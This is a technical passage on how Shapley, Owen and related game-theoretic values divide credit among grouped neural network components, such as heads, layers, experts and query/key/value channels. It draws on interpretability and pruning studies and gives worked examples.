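Someone who wants a single number for a whole layer can treat the layer as one player or add up the ordinary Shapley values of its heads. Game theorists have studied both. Van den Brink and Dietz (2014), in *Union Values for Games with Coalition Structure*, call them the union-Shapley value, where a group always joins with all its players, and the player-Shapley value, where the players join separately and the group receives their sum. Since the Owen values of a group's members add up to the group's value as one player, the gap between the two numbers is also the total credit that the group gains or loses when one moves from Shapley to Owen values:

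Gap for group G = Σ d(T) × [ 1 / m_T − g_T / t ]

The sum runs over all sets T that contain at least one member of G, and g_T is the number of G's members in T. A group gains from a positive dividend if it has fewer members in T than the average group in T, and from a negative dividend if it has more. In the three-head example, the pair {A1, A2} makes up two of the three members of the set with dividend −1. The pair is worth 1/2 as one player, while its heads' separate Shapley values add up to 1/3, so the gap is −1 × (1/2 − 2/3) = 1/6. With ten duplicates instead of two, the separate values would add up to only 1/11, but the group's value would still be 1/2.

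The formula is slightly different if the analyst merges only one group and leaves all other players separate. A set T with g_T members in the group then shrinks to t − g_T + 1 players, so the merged group receives 1/(t − g_T + 1) of the dividend, as Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, calculate. Subtracting the members' combined share of g_T/t gives

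Gap for G, with no other groups = −Σ d(T) × (g_T − 1)(t − g_T) / [ t × (t − g_T + 1) ]

The fraction is never negative, and it is zero if T has only one member in the group or none outside it, so pairs contribute nothing to this formula either. Merging a group therefore lowers its total where several of its members have synergy with outsiders, and raises it where they duplicate each other's work with outsiders.

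Van den Brink and Dietz separate the two values by a single axiom. *Multi-Player Agents in Cooperative TU-Games* (2012), an earlier version of their work, describes the condition that each value satisfies. With the union-Shapley value, a group's payoff does not change if two of its own players start to act as one. With the player-Shapley value, the combined payoff of two groups does not change if the groups join forces. In the network that needs all three heads, each value fails the other's condition. If heads 1 and 2 start as separate groups and then join, their combined union-Shapley value falls from 2/3 to 1/2, while their player-Shapley value remains 2/3. If they are already one group and the analyst starts counting them as a single head, their player-Shapley value falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

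Replacing the Shapley value with a different rule can remove the mismatch only by giving up another property. Van den Brink (2012) proved in *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality in Cooperative Games and Networks* that no rule can share out the full score, give nothing to players that never add anything, and keep the total of any two players unchanged when they merge. The Banzhaf value, which averages a player's added value over all coalitions with equal weight, keeps a merging pair's total unchanged. It gives A1 and A2 1/4 each and gives the merged pair 1/2. But it gives B 3/4, so the three heads' shares add up to 5/4 when the full score is 1.

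Even when the union-Shapley and player-Shapley values agree, they may not reflect how much is lost when a group is removed. Kępczyński and Skibski consider four players, where players 1 and 2 together produce one unit and players 3 and 4 together produce another. All interactions are pairwise, so both methods give {1, 2} and {1, 3} the same value of 1. Yet removing players 1 and 2 loses one unit, while removing players 1 and 3 loses both. They propose a third measure, the Union Shapley value, which despite its name differs from the union-Shapley value. It removes the members one at a time, recalculates the Shapley values after each removal, and adds up each member's value just before its removal. The order of removal doesn't affect the result. In terms of dividends, the group receives d(T)/t once for every set T that contains at least one of its members. This gives 1/2 to {1, 2} and 1 to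 {1, 3}.

For the duplicate heads, A1 has a Shapley value of 1/6 in the full network and A2 has a value of 1/2 once A1 is removed, so the Union Shapley value of the pair is 2/3. B alone also has 2/3. These equal values are reasonable as a measure of damage, since the network fails equally whether it loses B or both A heads. However, they do not divide credit, because they add up to 4/3. A researcher who wants to know the effect of removing a group of heads has reason to prefer the Union Shapley value, while the Owen value is more suitable for shares that must add up to the total.

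For input features, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that a group's value equals the sum of its members' values if the model's output is a sum of functions that each use only one group's features, and the groups are statistically independent. They need independence because their value function averages the model's output given the known features, which makes correlated features interact even in a model that only adds them. Together, the two conditions rule out every interaction between groups. This is stricter than necessary, because the equality still holds when pairs of features in different groups interact.

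*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger et al., 2021) reaches this conclusion about pairs for input features. Individual effects, interactions within a group and two-way interactions between groups all cancel out of the gap, and the paper suggests using what remains to measure the higher-order interactions between groups that a model has learned. A non-zero gap proves that such interactions exist, whether the players are inputs or heads, but a gap of zero doesn't rule them out. Take four components that score 0 with at most two on, 1 with three on, and 2 with all four on. Every set of three has a dividend of 1 and the full set has a dividend of −2, so all the interactions are of higher order. Yet each component's Owen value is 1/2 under every possible grouping, because grouping changes its shares of the two kinds of dividend by amounts that cancel, so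 the gap is zero for every group.

### Attribution conflicts between input variables

Two further studies, both on input variables rather than internal components, examine what goes wrong when a group's credit does not match its members' credits. In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) call this mismatch an "attribution conflict" and ask which sets of words, pixels or stones on a Go board a model treats as one unit. They describe a model's output as a sum of AND effects, which require every variable in a set to be present, and OR effects, which require at least one. The Shapley value splits each effect equally among the variables in its set.

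Zheng and colleagues define the attribution of a group S using only the effects that involve all of S. S receives the fraction |S|/|T| of any effect on a larger set T. They prove that the members' Shapley values sum to this attribution plus a conflict term, which is the sum of the members' shares in all effects that involve some but not all of S.

This notion of conflict is broader than the gap between a merged player's share and the sum of its members' shares. Suppose that variables 2 and 3 have a pairwise interaction worth 1 and there are no other effects. For the group {1, 2}, Zheng and colleagues' attribution is 0 and the conflict is 1/2, although the group receives 1/2 whether it is treated as one player or its members' shares are added. A conflict of this kind is evidence that the model does not use 1 and 2 as a unit, but it doesn't show that grouping them would change any variable's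 credit.

The size of the conflict can also depend on how one describes the game. If we describe the three-head example with AND effects alone, the effects are the dividends, and the group {A1, A2} has an attribution of −2/3 and a conflict of 1. OR effects alone, of 1 for B, 1 for {A1, A2} and −1 for all three heads, produce the same eight scores but give the group an attribution of 1/3 and no conflict. Zheng and colleagues search for the description with the smallest total effects, but here both have a total of 3.

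Their experiments measure what fraction of the effects on a group's variables comes from effects that involve the whole group, with each effect weighted by the group's share in it. They trained networks on 20 artificial functions with known interactions. The fraction averaged 0.948 for groups that the function always used as a whole, 0.590 for groups that it sometimes split, and 0.013 for groups that it always split. They also fine-tuned language models to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In BERT-large, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743, while "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half, scored 0.425. These two phrases are only examples, but the results on the artificial functions show that the measure can identify the correct groups when those groups are known.

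*Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) uses credit scoring to argue for treating related variables as one player instead of adding up their Shapley values. In one example, a model predicts default from income, the number of payments less than three months overdue, and the number more than three months overdue. For a client with only long-overdue payments, the Shapley values of the two overdue counts add up to about 1/2. If the bank instead recorded the total number of overdue payments and the number of long-overdue ones, the information and predictions would be the same, but the sum would rise to about 2/3. Under the original coding, the long-overdue count and income are each enough to push the prediction to its maximum, so the dividend rule splits the credit equally between them. The new coding turns one of these two redundant variables into two, so three variables share the credit,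 and two of them are in the overdue group. The group's value as one player is about 1/2 under both codings.

In another example, some of a client's debts become older, which makes default more likely, but the sum of the overdue variables' Shapley values falls from 1.25 to 1.00. When the variables are grouped as one player, the group's value stays at about 1.00. Chen and colleagues observed a similar reversal with a model trained on a public credit dataset. When they changed one of a client's payments from 30 to 60 days late, the sum of the overdue variables' Shapley values fell, but the sum of their Owen values did not.

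The argument about recoding also applies to networks. A layer's value as one player depends only on runs in which the whole layer is on or off, so it stays the same whether the analyst divides the layer into heads, neurons or something else. The sum of the parts' Shapley values can change with that choice. However, a layer's value can still change if the analyst splits a different layer into separate groups. In the same way, if the bank also split income into two variables, each enough to push the prediction to its maximum, and gave each its own group, the overdue group's value would fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

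## Choosing the groups in a network

To calculate Owen values for a network, one must first decide which of its components belong together. No published study appears to have applied the Owen value to neurons, attention heads or layers. The closest is *Agents that Matter* (2026), which compares it with the Shapley value and other rules for sharing credit in teams of AI agents, but its players are whole agents, not parts of a network. Several studies have calculated Shapley values for components, though, and these give some idea of which groupings would work.

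| Grouping | Example | Reason to choose it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons by MLP block | GPT-2 small: 12 groups of 3,072 | The neurons work in parallel and their outputs add up | Neurons in one block may do unrelated work |
| Heads by layer | GPT-2 small: 12 groups of 12 | The architecture fixes the groups | Circuits run across layers |
| Query, key and value channels by head | GPT-2 small: 144 groups of 3 | The three channels jointly produce one output | Query and key act as a pair, so three equal players may be wrong |
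| Experts by layer | Mixtral 8x7B: 32 groups of 8 | A token's route through a layer is a choice among its experts | Switching off a whole layer can wreck the model |
| Heads by role | The heads that write a name to the output | Heads with the same job count once | Roles depend on the task and on judgement |
| Clusters found from data | Neurons that interact strongly | The groups reflect measured behaviour | The same measurements may decide both the groups and the credit |

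### Groups that follow the architecture

Neurons, heads and experts all belong to larger parts of the network. An analyst can fix these parts as the groups before seeing any coalition scores, which prevents adjusting the groups to favour a particular component. The parts are also nested, with channels inside heads and heads inside layers, so the Winter value can divide credit at every level. Groups based on functional roles don't fit this nesting, because heads with the same role are often in different layers.

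The MLP block is the obvious group for neurons, because all the neurons in a block read the same input and their outputs add up to the block's output. Researchers often treat the whole block as one unit. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) does this in tracing how the language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, and warns that it hides which neurons are active and what each of them does. The Owen value would keep the block's total and also divide it among the neurons.

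In a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral, each layer has several MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router chooses only among the experts in its own layer, so a layer is a group of alternatives as well as a position in the network.

### Players in earlier studies

The first studies put components from all layers into a single game. *Neuron Shapley* did this in 2020 with the filters of image classifiers, the convolutional counterpart of neurons. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed the accuracy of the Inception-v3 classifier. In 2022, William Held and Diyi Yang treated the attention heads of multilingual language models as players. A model of fixed size gets worse at individual languages as it learns more of them, and they used Shapley values to find and prune the heads that cause this interference.

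*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) adopted their method. The method gives each head an on/off switch, samples random orders, and stops counting contributions once fewer than half the heads remain on. It also stops sampling a head once the sign of the head's value is clear at a chosen confidence level. Knowing the sign is enough to decide which heads help with a task, but not to divide the score among them.

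Other studies work on one layer at a time. In *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024), the players are the neurons of a single layer and the score is accuracy on validation data. Because the rest of the network stays on, this method uses only the Owen value's permitted orders in which that layer comes last. The results for different layers need not add up to the full score. If we treat {A1, A2} and {B} in the three-head example as two layers, the method gives 1/2 each to A1 and A2 and 1 to B, for a total of 2.

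Dixit and colleagues returned to a single game, with all 256 experts of Mixtral as players. An expert could join when any mix of experts from other layers was on. An Owen calculation with layers as groups would leave out the runs in which more than one layer is only partly on. They sampled 1,000 orders, which took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

By contrast, *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) sets up a separate game for each layer's experts, so that some can be deleted to save memory. A set's score is the number of times the router chose exactly that set while the model worked through 25 sample problems. The router always picks the same number of experts, so the scores of smaller sets are approximated. The game never turns an expert off, so a high value indicates that the router relies on that expert in certain combinations. It doesn't directly measure how much worse the answers would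 get without the expert.

The values are still useful for pruning. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 82.92% on seven benchmarks when intact, 81.31% after 40% of its experts were deleted based on their values, and 57.33% when the deletions were based on usage counts. Zhang got the 81.31% by keeping, in each layer, the smallest set of experts that held a given fraction of that layer's total value. Ranking all experts in one list gave 80.49%, and deleting equally many from each layer gave 79.58%. These differences are small, but they suggest that the number of deletions should vary by layer. Owen values would at least put experts from different layers on a common scale, since each layer's values would add up to its share of the model's performance.

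In *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) used whole transformer layers as players and 1 divided by perplexity as the score. For each layer, they took a window of three, five or seven neighbouring layers and tested every combination inside it, keeping all the layers outside it on. For LLaMA-7B, with 32 layers and a window of five, this requires 512 coalitions instead of about 4.3 billion. They then removed fewer weights from layers with high values, using a separate pruning method to choose which weights to remove.

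The benefit was clearest under heavy pruning. With 70% of LLaMA-7B's weights removed, perplexity was 15.10, compared with 18.42 when the same pruning method removed an equal fraction from every layer. With 50% removed, the two figures were 6.83 and 6.87. This procedure has two stages, like the Owen value, but its second stage does not divide a layer's value among its parts. The layer values also come from different games, one for each window, so they do not add up to the model's score.

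### When one layer can bring down the network

The risk of using whole layers as groups is easiest to see in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024). The players were the separate attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, including the mixture-of-experts parts of Mixtral, and the score was accuracy on six sets of questions. In each model, three parts near the input, which Zhang and colleagues call "cornerstone layers", had much higher values than the rest. In Llama 3 8B, these were both parts of the first layer and the feed-forward part of the second.

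| Model | Top three parts' share of total value | Average accuracy lost by removing one cornerstone | Average accuracy lost by removing one other part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

Removing a single cornerstone usually reduced the Llama models to guessing. Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six tasks.

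This reduces the credit given to every other component, as a simple model shows. Suppose a network scores at chance unless all three cornerstones are on, and that each further component j then raises the score by a fixed amount c(j). The set of j and the three cornerstones has dividend c(j), which the Shapley value splits equally among the four. Component j receives only c(j)/4, and the cornerstones receive the other three-quarters, even if they alone would do no better than chance. In three out of four random orders, at least one cornerstone arrives after j, so switching on j does not change the score.

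Grouping changes these fractions. The three cornerstones of Llama 3 8B lie in two layers, so a component in any later layer receives c(j)/3 if the groups are layers. It would receive c(j)/2 if all three cornerstones were in one group.

In a real network, however, whole-layer groups are likely to make matters worse. A coalition of half the heads will usually leave some heads on in every layer, whereas a coalition of half the layers turns the other half off completely. Zhang and colleagues point out that models perform at chance when many layers are off, so most coalitions may score at chance even if they include the cornerstone layers. A few layers then receive most of the credit, and the differences between heads in the remaining layers depend on the small number of coalitions in which the network still works.

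One remedy is to keep nearly all layers on. Zhang and colleagues never removed more than four players at once, and removed only neighbours together. For Llama 3 8B, which has 64 players, this measures a player's contribution only when 60 to 63 others are on. Those four sizes carry about 6% of the weight in the Shapley formula. The shares in the table therefore describe the effect of small removals and are not good estimates of the full Shapley shares. Zhang and colleagues accept that the cut-off makes the values too high but argue that it preserves their order. That would follow if the omitted contributions were close to zero for every layer, which they did not test.

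Small changes in the permitted coalitions can affect the attributions considerably. The three cornerstones of Llama 3 8B would account for about 47% of the total if one added up the losses from removing each part alone, compared with 29.1% when up to four parts could be off. One likely reason is that the cornerstones are close together, so once one is off, removing its neighbour adds little to the loss.

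*All for 1-Bit* (2026) also uses layers as players, but it turns a layer "off" by reducing its intermediate dimension rather than deleting it. The score is the full model's prediction loss. Because every layer keeps working, the network is less likely to collapse. The resulting values measure how much each layer benefits from its full width, which is what compression requires but is less informative about what the layer does.

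The analyst can also leave the cornerstones on permanently and not count them as players, so they get no credit. In the simple model, each other component j then receives all of c(j). The total to be shared becomes the full score minus the score with only the cornerstones on. This seems the best choice for comparing heads in later layers, since we already know that the network needs its first layer.

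### Layers cut across circuits

The heads of a layer run in parallel, so a head can use another head's output only if that head is in an earlier layer. Grouping heads by layer therefore separates every pair in which one head uses the other's output.

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, for the "Mary and John" sentences described earlier, runs through several layers. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Induction heads detect the same repetition through a different mechanism, using information from previous-token heads, which record what came just before each token. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) then make the name-mover heads attend less to the repeated name, and the name-mover heads write "Mary" to the output.

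Suppose a dividend belongs to four heads of this circuit: one induction head, two S-inhibition heads and one name mover. If both S-inhibition heads are in layer 8, grouping by layer gives them 1/6 of the dividend each and the other two heads 1/3 each. If one of them is in layer 7 instead, each of the four heads receives 1/4. Grouping by role gives the S-inhibition heads 1/6 each in both cases.

No grouping represents the direction of information flow. In the three-head example, A1 and A2 fetch a name and B turns it into an answer, but the Owen values would not change if B ran first and the coalition scores stayed the same. The order in which players join is also unrelated to the order of computation, so a permitted order may switch on layer 11 before layer 3.

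Some games depend on the direction of flow through the network. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) treats attention weights as the capacities of a network of pipes and calculates the largest possible flow through it. If all the players are in one layer, the flow out of each player is its Shapley value. This fails when the players are in several layers, because the same flow can pass through an early player and a later one, and the players' flows then add up to more than the total. In ablation games, Shapley and Owen values always add up to the total, even with players from several layers, but they treat the head that supplies information and the head that uses it as equal contributors to the result.

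An analyst who cares about connections could use the Myerson value, one of the other rules in *Agents that Matter*. It requires a graph of which players can communicate and applies the Shapley value to a game restricted by that graph. The graph would represent which heads read from which, although in the standard form its links have no direction either.

### Query, key and value inside one head

The smallest groups in the table are the query, key and value channels of a single head. A head compares one token's query vector with other tokens' key vectors to determine where to attend, then moves information as value vectors. *Circuit Fingerprints* calculates how much of a head's importance is due to each channel.

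The method starts from two prompts with different answers, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". It runs the answers "Paris" and "Rome" through the model by themselves and takes the difference between their vectors at the last layer, which gives a direction that separates the two answers. A channel that is on takes its activations from the first prompt, and a channel that is off takes them from the second. The score s of a coalition is how strongly the head's own output then points towards "Paris" and away from "Rome". There are eight coalitions per head, and the query's Shapley value is

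φ(Q) = 1/3 × [s(Q) − s(∅)] + 1/6 × [s(QK) − s(K)] + 1/6 × [s(QV) − s(V)] + 1/3 × [s(QKV) − s(KV)]

The formulas for the key and value channels have the same form. In GPT-2 small, most of the importance of name movers came from the query, while most of the importance of S-inhibition heads came from the key.

*Circuit Fingerprints* uses these shares to trace importance backwards. For each of a head's three channels, it calculates the fraction of the relevant signal that came from each earlier component, then weights those fractions by the channel's Shapley value. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits departed from the full model's behaviour by 0.06, compared with 0.03 for two gradient-based methods. That comparison tests the whole tracing procedure, not just the Shapley step.

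A simpler choice is to give each channel a third of the credit, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) does in a different tracing method. This matches the Shapley values if a head works only when all three channels come from the first prompt. But if the two prompts differ only in what the head copies, and not in where it attends, the value channel should get all the credit.

Grouping the channels can also make sense. The query and key affect the output only through the attention pattern, which determines which positions the head reads from, while the value channel determines what it can move from them. An analyst who thinks of these as two functions could put the query and key in one group and the value channel in another. For a head that needs all three, the Owen value would be 1/4 for the query, 1/4 for the key and 1/2 for the value channel.

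Grouping the channels by head would not change the attributions in *Circuit Fingerprints*. Each head has its own game and its own score, so what happens in one head cannot affect the score of another. Even if the games of all heads were combined, every non-zero dividend would lie inside a single head, and the Owen value splits such dividends exactly as the Shapley value does. Testing whether groups matter would require scoring the network's final answer and letting a change in one head affect the heads after it. In GPT-2 small, that game would have 432 players in 144 groups.

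### Ten heads sorted by role

Grouping heads by role requires a way to assign the roles. The Chinchilla study sorted heads by where they attend, with each attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at that position. It found four rough types: heads that attend to the correct answer's letter, heads that attend to all the letters about equally, heads that mostly attend to one fixed letter, and late heads that may amplify information already present. This method needs no coalition scores, but the types are specific to multiple-choice questions, and the same heads might need different labels on another task. Sorting heads by their query and key shares would use coalition scores, but only those of the separate games inside each head.

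Heads without a known role also need a group. Suppose a dividend belongs to a name mover, an S-inhibition head and two unlabelled heads. If all unlabelled heads form one group, the two labelled heads receive 1/3 each and the others 1/6 each. If each unlabelled head is its own group, all four receive 1/4.

The usual argument for role groups is that heads with the same role do the same job and should count once. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues ran the closest test of this in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026). They tested all 1,024 coalitions of ten heads from the name circuit in GPT-2 small, using mean ablation. The score was the margin between the right name and the repeated one, averaged over 30 prompts. They repeated the experiment with five samples of prompts. The whole calculation took about 21 minutes on an ordinary processor.

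For each pair of heads, Aghilar and colleagues measured how much switching on one head changes what the other adds, for every combination of the remaining eight heads. They recorded the largest increase as the pair's synergy and the largest decrease as its redundancy.

| Heads | Number of pairs | Average synergy | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers with each other | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
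| S-inhibition heads with each other | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Induction and duplicate-token | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The paper describes pairs within a role as mainly redundant, but its figures for the ten heads show more synergy than redundancy in both roles that have several members. In a larger version with 26 heads, redundancy is slightly higher than synergy, at 0.236 to 0.203 for name movers and 0.158 to 0.148 for S-inhibition heads. That version has 67 million coalitions, so its figures presumably come from a sample and may miss the true extremes. All these figures are extremes, not averages, so one unusual combination can give a pair high synergy. They don't establish that heads with the same role are duplicates.

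The strongest redundancy among the ten is between heads 5.5 and 3.0 (head 5 of layer 5 and head 0 of layer 3, counting from zero). Head 5.5 is an induction head and 3.0 is a duplicate-token head, so grouping by role or by layer separates them. Yet both supply the S-inhibition heads with the information that a name has occurred before. The role labels describe how a head works. If we grouped heads by what they supply to later heads instead, 5.5 and 3.0 would form a pair much like A1 and A2. A grouping by role therefore needs to specify whether "role" means how a head works or what it supplies to later heads.

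For these ten heads, grouping by layer only subdivides the role groups, because each layer contains heads of only one role. The name movers split into {9.6, 9.9} and {10.0}, and the S-inhibition heads into {7.3, 7.9} and {8.6, 8.10}. The other three heads are alone under both groupings. Of the 120 possible sets of three heads, role groups change how the dividend is split, compared with the Shapley value, for 57 and layer groups for 24. The two groupings give different splits for 43. With 26 heads, the groupings conflict more seriously. Layer 10 alone has two name movers, two backup name movers and a "negative" name mover, which tends to make the right answer less likely.

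Whether these differences affect the credit depends on interactions among three or more heads. Aghilar and colleagues do not report the dividends, but their results imply that such interactions exist. They also calculate a synergy score for each head, which is the most it adds in any context minus what it adds when the other nine are off. If heads interacted only in pairs, this score would equal the sum of the head's synergies with each partner. For head 5.5, the pairs sum to about 2.42, but the head's score is 1.14. The corresponding figures for redundancy are 0.85 and 0.15. The paper's figures for the pairs are not entirely consistent, since the strongest pair has a net synergy of 0.193 but a group that includes it has an average of 0.380. However, the gap in redundancy hardly depends on those pairs.

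A negative interaction is not always a sign of duplication. Name mover 9.6 adds 0.153 to the margin when the other nine heads are off, but lowers it by 1.214 in its worst context. The study counts the whole drop of 1.368 as redundancy. A duplicate such as A2 adds nothing once A1 is on, but it does no harm. Most of the drop for head 9.6 is interference, and counting the head once with other name movers would not be a sensible way to correct for that.

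Name mover 10.0 lowers the margin by 0.235 when it is the only one of the ten heads switched on, but raises it by up to 0.783 in other contexts. Aghilar and colleagues describe it as nearly invisible to tests of single heads. Their test switches on one head while the other nine are off, whereas the more common test removes one head from an intact network. A name mover will look weak in their test if it depends on S-inhibition heads in earlier layers.

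So the study doesn't show whether role groups or layer groups are better. Putting the name movers in one group would raise their combined credit if they mainly duplicate each other in the work they do with other heads, and lower it if they mainly have synergy with those heads. The 1,024 scores are enough to calculate exact Shapley values, and exact Owen values under both groupings, without running the model again. These calculations would be an easy first application of the Owen value to attention heads.

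### Clusters found from data

The remaining option is to base the groups on measurements. Dixit and colleagues clustered the filters of an image generator by the similarity of their contributions. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) looks for coalitions of neurons inside each MLP block of a language model. The title refers to hedonic games, in which players have preferences about whom they share a group with. The study then uses connection weights and neuron activity to match each layer's coalitions with those of the next and see which persist, split, merge or disappear. Typically, 60–75% disappear from one layer to the next.

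Despite that figure, later layers may still use the features these neurons compute, because neurons can affect all later layers through the residual stream and the study compares only adjacent ones. This limitation is one reason the study calls the analysis exploratory. But the figure does suggest that clusters found within single layers can't simply be joined into groups that follow a circuit through the network. A neuron in two clusters would also have to be assigned to just one of them.

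If the same examples determine both the clusters and the credit, chance patterns in the data can affect both. Suppose that A2 happened to fail on the sampled prompts. A clustering method might then pair A1 with B, and under that grouping the Owen value gives A2 no credit even when A2 works perfectly. It is safer to find the clusters on one set of examples and calculate the values on another.

Clustering that puts strongly interacting components in the same group would also bring the Owen value closer to the Shapley value. Most of the large dividends would then lie inside groups, where the two values split them in the same way.

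## Dividing credit between groups of unequal size

After choosing the groups, the analyst still has to decide how much weight each one should have. The Owen value implicitly weights them equally, because it treats each group as a single player in the game between groups, regardless of size. In GPT-2 small, a head with 64 dimensions therefore gets the same weight as an MLP block with 3,072 neurons.

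Suppose the score rises by 1 only when the whole head and the whole block are on. The Owen value gives each group 1/2, so each of the head's 64 dimensions gets 1/128 and each of the block's 3,072 neurons gets 1/6,144, although the score depends equally on all of them. The Shapley value would give all 3,136 parts the same amount, so the block would receive 98% of the credit. The two rules differ here because every neuron takes part in the interaction. If the gain depended on only one neuron and one dimension, both rules would split it equally between them.

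### When groups should count equally

Counting groups equally is useful when the number of players in a group depends on how finely the analyst chose to divide it. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues used Owen values for this reason in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025), with inputs as the players. Their model, SHAPformer, forecasts a week of hourly electricity demand from the previous week's demand and other series such as temperature, holidays and the hour of the day. They divided past demand into seven players, one for each day, and made each of the other series one player.

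Ordinary Shapley values would count each day of past demand as one player, the same as the whole temperature series. Hertel and colleagues wanted past demand as a whole to count the same as each of the other series, so they grouped the seven days and then divided the group's credit among them. If an interaction involves all seven days and the holiday series, the Shapley value assigns 7/8 of the dividend to past demand, while the Owen value assigns it 1/2.

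SHAPformer switches inputs off by blocking the model's attention to them. During training it blocks inputs at random, so the model learns to forecast from incomplete data. The version for real German grid data has 13 players and therefore 8,192 coalitions, and the model ran all of them in 0.6 seconds per explanation. Grouping the players didn't reduce the number of runs, because only one group has more than one member, so every coalition still appears in the Owen formula, with a different weight.

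Past demand came out as the most important input. Two other methods, applied to an ordinary transformer, gave it much less importance and favoured the hour and the day of the week. However, the comparison changes the model, the way of removing inputs and the sharing rule at once, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the grouping.

Alonso-Meijide, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2015), in *The Owen and Banzhaf-Owen values revisited*, state the general property behind this use, that merging two members of a group into one player does not change the values of players outside the group. The temperature series would therefore have received the same credit if Hertel and colleagues had divided past demand into 168 hours instead of seven days. A head's credit does not depend on whether the analyst divides an MLP block in another group into 3,072 neurons or ten clusters. This seems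 a good reason to prefer equal counting in networks, where the choice of unit is often arbitrary.

### Groups on their own

Other rules make different assumptions about how groups deal with each other. The oldest comes from Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze, who assumed in 1974 that no credit passes between groups. Let φ_G(i) be player i's Shapley value when only the members of its group G take part and every other group stays off. The Aumann–Drèze value is simply

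AD(i) = φ_G(i)

The members of each group G divide v(G), the group's value with all other players off. In this and the next formula, v is the score minus the score with every player off. Aumann and Dreze, in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, prove that this is the only rule that divides v(G) among each group's members and satisfies additivity, the null-player axiom and a form of symmetry within groups. However, the shares need not add up to the full network's score.

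With the groups {A1, A2} and {B}, neither group scores anything alone, so the Aumann–Drèze value gives all three heads 0 even though the full network scores 1. If each layer of a transformer were a group, the layers would probably also receive little or no credit, since one layer can hardly do a task with all the others off. With {A1, B} and {A2}, the first group scores 1 alone and its heads receive 1/2 each. The Aumann–Drèze value is therefore better suited to measuring what a proposed circuit can do by itself than to dividing credit across a whole network.

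Yoshio Kamijo's two-step value also starts from what each group can do alone, but it distributes the full score. If Φ(G) is the Shapley value of group G in the game between groups, then

TS(i) = φ_G(i) + [ Φ(G) − v(G) ] / g

The second term is the surplus the group gains by working with other groups, split equally among its g members. In *A two-step Shapley value in a cooperative game with a coalition structure*, Kamijo (2007) justifies the equal split on the grounds that real groups, such as workers in a firm, tend to help their own members.

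For the groups {A1, B} and {A2}, the first group earns 1 alone and there is no surplus, so the two-step value gives A1 and B 1/2 each. The Owen value gives 1/4 to A1 and 3/4 to B because it accounts for A2's ability to replace A1, whereas the two-step value depends only on what A1 and B do without A2. For {A1, A2} and {B}, neither group earns anything alone and each receives a surplus of 1/2. A1 and A2 then receive 1/4 each and B receives 1/2, as with the Owen value.

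The two-step value violates the null-player axiom. Kamijo compares it with the Owen value in a game that we can describe with three new heads, X, Y and Z. The network's score is 1 if X and Y are both on and 0 otherwise, so Z has no effect. If the groups are {X} and {Y, Z}, the Owen value gives 1/2 to X, 1/2 to Y and 0 to Z. The two-step value gives Y and Z 1/4 each, because neither raises the score when only their group is on. Someone looking for the heads that matter would not want to credit Z, though an equal split may be fair among colleagues.

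With whole layers as groups, the problem could be much worse. If a layer's heads have no effect while the other layers are off, φ_G(i) is 0 for all of them, and each head receives an equal share of the layer's credit. The result then contains no information about the individual heads. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads grouped by layer, the method needs only 53,224 coalitions, while the exact Owen values need about 101 million. The extra coalitions measure how a head works with the other layers.

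### Weighting groups by size

The weighted Shapley value divides each dividend in proportion to fixed weights instead of equally. Applied to groups, with each group's number of members as its weight, it gives group G

Φ_w(G) = Σ D(T) × g / n_T

where the sum runs over all sets T of groups that include G, D(T) is the dividend of T in the game between groups, and n_T is the total number of players in those groups. This differs from dividing the dividend by how many members of each group take part, which Besner showed leads back to the ordinary Shapley value. Here a group's whole membership counts, including members that have nothing to do with the interaction.

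One reason to weight groups by size is a puzzle named after the economist John Harsanyi. In a network that needs all three of its heads, grouping two of them lowers their Owen values from 1/3 to 1/4 each. If the heads were people, joining forces would weaken their position. Weighting by size gives the pair 2/3, which restores the original shares. Another reason is that groups may represent different numbers of people. Kamijo (2007), in *A collective value*, quotes Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet's examples of parties, cities and management boards.

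There are at least three ways to divide the group's credit among its members:

- Fixed weights: this follows the second stage of the Owen value, and any subset that stands in for G keeps the full weight g. Levy and McLean proposed the general form of this rule.
- Relaxed weights: the same, except that each subset has a weight equal to its own size. This is Vidal-Puga's version.
- The collective value: Kamijo's two-step formula with Φ_w(G) in place of Φ(G).

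Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga compare the fixed and relaxed versions with the Owen value. The groups {A1, A2} and {B} have weights 2 and 1, so the pair receives 2/3 and B receives 1/3. A1 and A2 are interchangeable, so each receives 1/3 under all three versions.

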